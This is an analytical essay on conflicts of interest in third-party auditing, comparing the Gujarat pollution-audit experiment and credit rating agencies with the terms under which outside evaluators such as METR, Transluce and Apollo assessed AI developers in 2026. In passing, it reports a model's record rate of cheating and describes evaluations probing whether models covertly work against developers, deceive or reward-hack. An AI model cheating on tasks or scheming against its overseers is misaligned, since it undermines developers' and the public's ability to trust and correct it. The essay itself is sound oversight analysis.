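Liability can put much more money at stake than a fee, but only if someone has the assets to pay. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under recent American proposals, including the FRONTIER Act now before Congress, developers would typically choose and pay the private organisations that certify them. The article would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own capital. An insurer has far more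 to lose than a start-up, and it loses money when harm occurs, whether or not anyone proves that a report was false. Insurance works less well for harm that appears years later, that nobody can trace to a particular model, or that exceeds what any insurer could pay.

The least expensive remedy may be to reduce the gain from lying. The start-up in the first example gained $2 million because the developer would renew its contract if its report was lenient. If a regulator assigned the work and decided on renewals, the start-up might gain only what it saved by skipping tests, perhaps $200,000. At a 10% chance of discovery, a loss of $2 million, which it could afford, would then be enough to keep it honest.

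## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit: the Gujarat experiment and credit ratings

In 2009, the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat let economists run a large trial in which half of the industrial plants could no longer choose their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors at those plants became about 80% less likely to pass off an illegal pollution reading as legal. Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest in a far larger market. Nobody has run such an experiment on them, so the evidence comes from historical accidents and is more disputed.

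### The ordinary audit system

The High Court of Gujarat introduced pollution audits in 1996 because the regulator's inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire an audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

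The rules looked strict on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked being closed and having its water and electricity cut off.

The prices suggest that many auditors did not do the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely read them, and the industry had gone to court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them.

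To find out how false the reports were, Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements at plants that had hired their own auditors. The table gives the results for suspended particulate matter (small particles and droplets in chimney gas), which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Reading | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
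| Within the limit | 93% | 41% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the repeat measurements did not. If the bunching had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning their emissions just enough to comply or a friendly regulator setting the limit at a level most plants already met, the repeat measurements would have bunched too. The auditors also reported too few very clean plants, probably because it costs less to write down a number just under the limit than to measure anything.

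Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings were within the limit, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. The auditors may not be responsible for all of that 29-percentage-point gap, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, whereas the engineers came unannounced. But a temporary clean-up is unlikely to put three quarters of plants in the same narrow band.

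### Four changes to the auditors' terms

The trial covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for two years and left the other 240 in the ordinary system.

Under the new rules, a lottery assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant could not refuse. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings, which was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.

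College engineers then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, for the same pollutants and at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where the engineers would go. The colleges were licensed to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they were checking.

In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

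d = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings,

then averaged d over the water pollutants, averaged it over the air pollutants, and took the mean of the two. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor with ten plants would lose 175,000 rupees by falling from the top group to the bottom one, even though engineers had repeated only a fraction of its readings. In this way a small sample of checks affected what the auditor earned for all its work.

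This score is itself a proxy that auditors could game. It averages positive and negative differences, so an auditor could offset a reading that was too low on one pollutant with one that was too high on another. Two years may have been too short for any auditor to try this.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, from 29%, but did not end them. Auditors still reported that 39% of the plants under the new rules were just below the particulate limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

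Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants the lottery had assigned them than at plants that had hired them. Because the same firms reported more truthfully under the lottery system, the difference cannot come from more honest firms joining the trial.

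About six months after the last audits, engineers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (standard error 0.10) at the plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports a 28% reduction.

This result is less secure than the one on reporting, because it depends partly on a few plants in the ordinary system that had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 (standard error 0.06). They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had bad records and polluted heavily on other measures too. The improvement was mostly in water pollution, and air pollution changed little.

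The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for smaller violations. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed the behaviour of the plants that had reason to fear these penalties.

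Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which part did the work?

All four changes applied to the same plants, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. There were too few plants to test each change on its own. The best clue comes from the bonus for accuracy, which started a year later than the other changes. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling from season to season, but when the bonus began it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations (standard error 0.09) relative to the trend and to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, unless something else changed for those plants at the same time.

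There is less evidence for back-checks alone. Late in the trial, engineers also began to visit plants in the ordinary system. Auditors reported more accurately on plants in that system if engineers had recently checked one of their clients there, apparently because they realised that their clients could be checked again.

A higher fee alone probably would not have helped. Measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the numbers, and the auditor collected the flat fee either way. Audit firms that worked in both systems earned the extra income and still filed false reports elsewhere.

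Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. If nobody checked, an assigned auditor could take a bribe, and if the fee did not cover the measurements, the auditor would have to invent some of the readings. In the inequality for truthful reporting, assignment lowers the gain from a false report, back-checks raise the chance of discovery, and pay for accuracy adds to the loss. The experiment did not test the lottery alone, so a regulator that copied only that part could not rely on its results.

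Gujarat kept most of the package of reforms. According to 3ie, which funded the evaluation, the state's revised scheme of January 2015 assigns auditors at random, pays them a set fee and has academic auditors do rechecks. J-PAL adds that software now makes the assignments, so officials cannot steer them either.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since put random assignment into national rules. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and they also list audits that an auditor takes on "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company under audit. The guidelines will have to reconcile those audits with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

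The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues mention that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors, and a permanent scheme gives them much more time to do so.

### When the borrower pays for the rating

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold only bonds rated BBB or better, known as investment grade, and banks must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. A better rating therefore lowers a company's borrowing costs whether or not the company has become safer.

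Credit rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging bond issuers instead, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share the ratings they had bought (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*).

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in July 1974. For the four years between, the two largest agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bonds cannot explain why the gap closed, because Moody's was rating the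 same bonds.

S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this saved an issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests that the conflict of interest caused the rise.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favorable explanation of the same events. A company that pays for its rating may also share private information with the agency. After agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than those of agencies paid by investors, and their more optimistic ratings tended to precede higher profits.

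Both accounts can be partly right. An agency with better information can rank bonds more accurately and still rate all of them slightly too high. Investors comparing two bonds mainly need the ranking, but a rule that lets a pension fund buy anything rated BBB depends on the level of the rating.

The same distinction weakens one defence of the system. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that payment by issuers gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that higher-rated bonds defaulted less often, even among the mortgage products at the centre of the 2008–2009 crisis. This is evidence that the ranking held up, but AAA bonds can default less often than BBB bonds and still default far more often than an AAA rating implies.

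Having investors pay for ratings again might not solve the problem. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An investor who has to hold highly rated bonds but wants a high return also benefits from a generous rating. By contrast, the fund that paid the auditors in Gujarat had nothing to gain from a low reading.

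### Shopping for a rating

Ratings can be inflated even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves AA, and each agency independently rates it AAA a quarter of the time, AA half the time and A a quarter of the time. The issuer asks several agencies for a rating, then pays for and publishes only the highest.

| Published rating | One agency asked | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
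| AAA | 25% | 44% | 58% |
| AA | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| A | 25% | 6% | 2% |

Economists call this rating shopping. The arithmetic is the same when a developer tests many variants on Chatbot Arena and publishes the best score. Investors could correct for the selection if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked, but they see only the published rating.

Shopping for ratings also rewards lenient agencies. Suppose one of the three agencies starts turning every A into an AA and half of its AAs into AAAs. If the issuer picks at random when the best ratings tie, that agency's share of the business rises from 33% to 52%, and the two strict agencies drop to 24% each. The loss of clients gives the strict agencies a reason to loosen their ratings too.

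Issuers can gain from shopping for ratings only if the agencies sometimes disagree. Becker and Milbourn cite a theoretical model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which more complex products lead to more shopping and a larger bias. This is one reason to worry most about structured products, which are claims on the payments from a bundle of many loans. CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Antitrust and Credit Rating Agencies* (2014) attributes inflated ratings of these products to shopping combined with monopsony power, the power a dominant buyer has over its suppliers.

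Companies have less scope to shop for favorable ratings on ordinary corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P rate practically every taxable bond that companies sell to the public in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company cannot suppress a bad rating. The agencies can do this because public companies publish detailed accounts. The issuer of a structured product can prevent a rating by withholding the information needed to produce it.

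A company can still seek an additional rating. In July 2005, an influential bond index switched from sorting bonds by the lower of their Moody's and S&P ratings to using the middle of three ratings, including one from Fitch, the third large agency. If Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, a Fitch rating could then lift it into the investment-grade group but could not push it down. Becker and Milbourn found that bonds with a Fitch rating had slightly lower ratings from the other two agencies, consistent with issuers seeking a more favorable rating. But they cite a study by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann that found no sign that Fitch was especially generous at the investment-grade boundary.

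A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required issuers to pay the agencies upfront. An agency paid this way earns something even if the issuer dislikes its opinion, but it may still lose the next contract.

### Reputation as a defence

Rating agencies have long replied that their reputation keeps them honest, because investors would ignore an agency that was often wrong, and issuers would then have no reason to pay it. A former vice-president of Moody's said in 1995 that the company's track record was its "bread and butter".

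The economic argument goes back to Klein and Leffler. In their model, a seller provides good quality as long as the future profits from a good name are worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. *Reputation and competition* (2009), an earlier draft of Becker and Milbourn's study, applies this model to ratings. Suppose a good name brings an agency an extra $50 million a year. Discounted at 10% a year, that income is worth $500 million today, far more than any one client could offer.

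But the deterrent shrinks if investors are slow to notice. If they take ten years, the present value of the loss falls to $193 million. If competition also cuts the extra profit to $20 million, the present value falls to $77 million. A temporary boom adds to the temptation, because the agency can win more business now than it can expect later. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007.

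Competition can also give sellers a reason to protect their reputations. In a model by the economist Johannes Hörner, a bad reputation hurts a seller only if its customers can go elsewhere. Whether another rating agency helps or hurts is therefore an empirical question.

In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn compared what happened to Moody's and S&P's ratings across these industries. Where Fitch had gained more of the market, Moody's and S&P's ratings were higher and less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded.

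Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as the rest to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where default is hard to predict, and found that accounting ratios predicted default no worse where Fitch had grown. They also repeated the analysis using the growth expected from Fitch's 1995 market shares, which later events could not have influenced. They conclude that competition most likely weakened the agencies' concern for their reputation.

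Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute this. After accounting for unobserved differences between industries, they find no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. This finding does not directly address the result on predicting default, but it makes the case against competition much less certain.

Evidence from other markets is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government ratings between 2000 and 2016 and found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies in which ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that previously had only one rater.

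Reputation seems to work best when the people who rely on a judgement also pay for it and soon learn whether it was right. Becker and Milbourn give the example of analysts who forecast company earnings. Investors pay these analysts indirectly and learn within about a year whether their forecasts were right, and competition has made the analysts less biased. By contrast, a company's bond may not mature until 10 or 20 years after its first rating.

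Reputation can also fail after investors have noticed a problem. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with their agency had better ratings but did not default less often. Investors paid less for those companies' bonds, so they seem to have known the ratings were too high. But a rule that treats every BBB bond alike would not correct for this, so the company would still benefit from its rating under that rule. The finding also supports changing auditors regularly, although Gujarat's ordinary system had a three-year limit and false reports were still widespread.

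Duflo and colleagues think reputation matters more in markets with few auditors, and they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy earned higher fees even in Gujarat. But they take recent American history as a sign that even a market with very few firms needs a regulator.

### The American plan for a central board

After the financial crisis, Senator Al Franken and Representative Brad Sherman proposed a system similar to the Gujarat lottery. The Nation's *Is Credit Rating Agency Reform Being Lost in the SEC Shuffle?* describes a non-profit board that would assign rating agencies to issuers instead of letting issuers choose. The plan covered structured products, for which issuers could most easily shop for favorable ratings.

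The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study the idea first. The SEC would then have to set up an assignment system unless it decided an alternative would serve the public better, according to the law firm Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

The SEC delivered its study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the study considered three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing programme for ratings that issuers have not asked for, and new ways of paying rating agencies. It recommended a round-table discussion. The SEC held one the following May, with a panel on each option (SEC, *Credit Ratings Roundtable*, 2013), but it has never set up the board.

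An assignment board would have stopped issuers from shopping for the initial rating. It might also have removed a reason for agencies to be accurate, because an agency that gets its share of the work regardless of quality can save money by doing it badly. The board could have favoured agencies with good records, but those records would have taken years to build up. The Gujarat experiment avoided this delay by having the auditors' work checked almost at once.

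### What made the remedy work in Gujarat

Some of the favourable conditions were political. 3ie notes that a court was already supervising pollution control and that plants, auditors and officials all agreed the old system had failed. The regulator helped design the trial and could force plants to accept the auditors they were given.

The market also suited the trial, because more auditors volunteered than were needed and any licensed firm could audit any of the plants after a day's visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs months to learn a client's business. The colleges supplied checkers who had the right equipment and no stake in the result, and the regulator punished at least the worst offenders.

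Most important, the auditors were reporting a physical quantity that someone else could measure again. An engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of instrument. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but an auditor whose readings are too low at plant after plant can't credibly blame that variation.

A credit rating offers no such check. Suppose an agency gives 100 bonds a grade that should mean a 1% chance of default, but their real chance is 2%. Investors should expect two defaults instead of one, but an honest agency's bonds would also produce two or more about 26% of the time, and investors have to wait years to count them. An AI evaluator's report can contain both kinds of claim. Another organisation could repeat a benchmark on the same version of a model if the developer gave it access, but a judgement that the model is unlikely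 to cause a disaster is much more like a credit rating.

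## The terms on which AI evaluators worked in 2026

An outside organisation can test an unreleased AI model only if the developer lets it, and the developer usually sets the conditions. Several evaluators published the conditions they accepted in 2026. Some refuse fees, so they depend on developers mainly for access. In all these agreements, the developer had a say in who evaluated it and could keep some material out of the published report.

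### Approval before publication

OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and the excerpts do not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. Both the tester's work and the terms of the contract count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers all its testers compensation that never depends on the results, either money or free use of its models, and some decline it.

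METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary METR published. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check for confidential information and not interfere with its judgements about risk. METR reports that the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

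The summary gives METR's account some support, because it included facts OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet, such as Sol's record rate of cheating. But a veto can have an effect even if the developer never uses it, because an evaluator may leave out whatever it expects the developer to reject.

### A report the companies could not veto

METR obtained better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information in response to their comments.

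The companies could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were left out without notice. Any company could also leave the project silently until it approved the use of its information. The report names four companies, and readers cannot tell whether any others took part and left.

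Silent exits have an effect similar to that of rating shopping. Suppose one company in five has an alarming problem, and half of those companies withdraw after seeing the evaluator's findings, while all the others stay. Then 11% of the companies in the published report have an alarming problem, instead of 20%. Readers could allow for this if they knew how many companies had withdrawn.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

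In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, with embedded evaluators as a first step. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see some of its internal systems. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies committed to giving these outsiders employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made that promise on 12 September.

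Ten days later OpenAI published principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would get time to fix problems before an evaluator published them, and could request redactions. A delay is sensible when the finding is a security hole that others could exploit, but less justified when the finding is that a company's safety argument is weak.

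OpenAI named its first four embedded organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

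Transluce gave the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. They can also examine selected tests, safety documents and many records of past training. If they want more, OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

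Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, although Transluce may tell readers if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also may not publish any results from this pilot about models that only OpenAI's own staff use.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report, so somebody with authority over the company will know what the public version leaves out. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee if it cannot settle them with OpenAI's managers. But the committee is part of the organisation being assessed, and Transluce's published terms do not require the committee to act on what it reads.

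Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the project's publication terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

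This rule protects OpenAI against careless or mistaken remarks. It also means that if an employee warns Apollo about an undocumented problem, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the employees with the most to report.

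OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### What Anthropic allowed

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic provided the data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR relies on donations and accepts no pay for its evaluations, but developers have given it free access to models, which it also uses for its own research.

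Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

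These terms resemble Transluce's, since in both cases the developer can redact evidence and the evaluator can disclose that it did. But METR could publish conclusions about progress inside Anthropic, including an estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers have to take much of that estimate on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for a second group to see it.

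METR also received a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

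The public wording was therefore accurate as a central estimate but gave readers little idea of how close it was to two. An evaluator with only the public report could not have found this out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold.

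### Four safeguards

The table compares these agreements with the reformed audits in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | Who paid | Who re-checks the work | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat reform | A lottery | A central fund | College engineers, for a random 20% of readings | The auditor reports to the regulator |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR's donors, with access from OpenAI | No repeat arranged | METR, with OpenAI's approval |
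| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Each company chose to take part | METR's donors, with access from the companies | No repeat arranged | METR, after redactions |
| METR on Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Anthropic invited METR | METR's donors, with access from Anthropic | No repeat arranged | METR, after redactions it can disclose |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | A board committee reads the full report but need not repeat any tests | Transluce, after redactions, on released models only |

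Publication rights improved most during the year. In June, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. By November, evaluators could at least disclose that a developer had removed something important. Developers still chose their evaluators, and none of the published terms provides for an independent repeat of the work.

Anyone can repeat public tests on a model once it is on sale, but nobody outside the company that developed it can re-examine a training run or internal messages unless the company agrees. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects its evaluators to take different parts of a safety argument according to their expertise. This makes good use of scarce specialists, but each question may get only one outside opinion. OpenAI could let a second team repeat a random sample of the first team's checks, which would cost much less than a second full assessment.

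### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum conditions so that developers cannot offer each of them different terms. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the network's first standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025. AEF-1 includes a checklist of disclosures and sets conditions for independent evaluations, one of which is that the developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. METR used the standard for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI.

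The network followed this in September 2026 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people had signed it when it appeared, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some other signatories work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, so they have an interest in developers inviting more of it.

The letter rules out any payment or other reward that depends on an evaluator's findings. It also rules out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, and those that do other significant business with AI companies. It says developers should use several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to speak to the board without anyone filtering what they say, and should be protected from retaliation, including retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. Their access should match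 that of senior employees who do comparable work.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI meets only some of these conditions. Transluce takes no fee, controls its own report and can reach a board committee. But OpenAI can request the removal of any non-public information, whereas the letter allows redactions only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. The agreement restricts publication further by banning results about internal-only models, and it gives Transluce less access than an employee has.

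Transluce presumably judged that limited access was better than none. It calls the pilot a first step and plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. It may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second. The letter's ban on "other reward" could cover renewed access, but an outsider would struggle to prove that a developer had ended a relationship because of a bad review.

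Goodfire's position is more awkward. Its main audience at OpenAI is the company's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Help with debugging can make a model safer, but it is not an independent evaluation.

### Objections to the standard

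The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the network's members are not independent in the ordinary sense. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities that finance evaluators, and employees who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the organisations that monitored those companies.

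People involved in the network responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard. He replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard has serious gaps. Its checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, finished a consulting job there or is waiting for an offer can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

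Bak-Coleman describes three evaluators who had ties to the companies they assessed. One worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic while discussing a job with the company. Another contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report after recently leaving OpenAI, one of the companies it covered. A third had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its safety documentation for GPT-4o, then helped write a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

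He gives no evidence that any of these ties changed a finding. His source for the job talks is METR's disclosures page, so METR seems to have revealed more than the checklist required. But a standard should not depend on voluntary disclosure. AEF-1 could easily close this gap by requiring disclosure of jobs and consulting in the past four years and of any current job talks. OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators already provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A ban on all former employees would be harder to justify, because many people with the necessary skills have worked for a developer.

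AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any stake the competitor holds. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, a year and a half before Goodfire began work at OpenAI. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic still holds its stake or has any control over Goodfire. An investor in this position might prefer a harsh report on its rival, so a conflict of interest does not always favour the developer being evaluated.

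Bak-Coleman raises two further objections that are harder to answer. The first is that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to influence evaluators. An evaluator may worry that the company will not invite it back after a critical report, even if nobody makes a threat. The second is that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator that knew about these stakes could publish them, but it would still need the donors' money.

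Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold their shares. He answers that public trust depends on the structure as well as on individuals' motives. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy uses a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. By that test, the job talks and the donors' stakes both deserve disclosure. Whether they make an assessment worthless is a separate question, which a second assessment by people with different ties could help answer.

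### Whether dependence has changed any report

No AI evaluator is documented to have falsified a safety report to please a developer. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since hardly anyone could find out. In Gujarat, pollution audits had been compulsory for more than a decade before engineers repeated the measurements and found how often auditors reported illegal pollution as legal.

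The clearest evidence of a milder influence comes from METR, which acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with developers affected the design of the Frontier Risk Report and some smaller decisions. One result was the option of a silent exit. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

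Dropping a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. It makes a report lenient only if equally weak praise stays in, and readers cannot check whether it does. The lack of comparisons between companies seems a greater loss, because a regulator would want to know which one had the weakest safeguards. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it reported anything it believed to be false.

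METR has also criticised a developer whose cooperation it needed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the dispute concerned a survey about use of the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR added that the argument overlooked the possibility that a model could substantially speed up AI research before it could automate it.

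METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote an updated review to cover the changes, but recommended that readers use the original.

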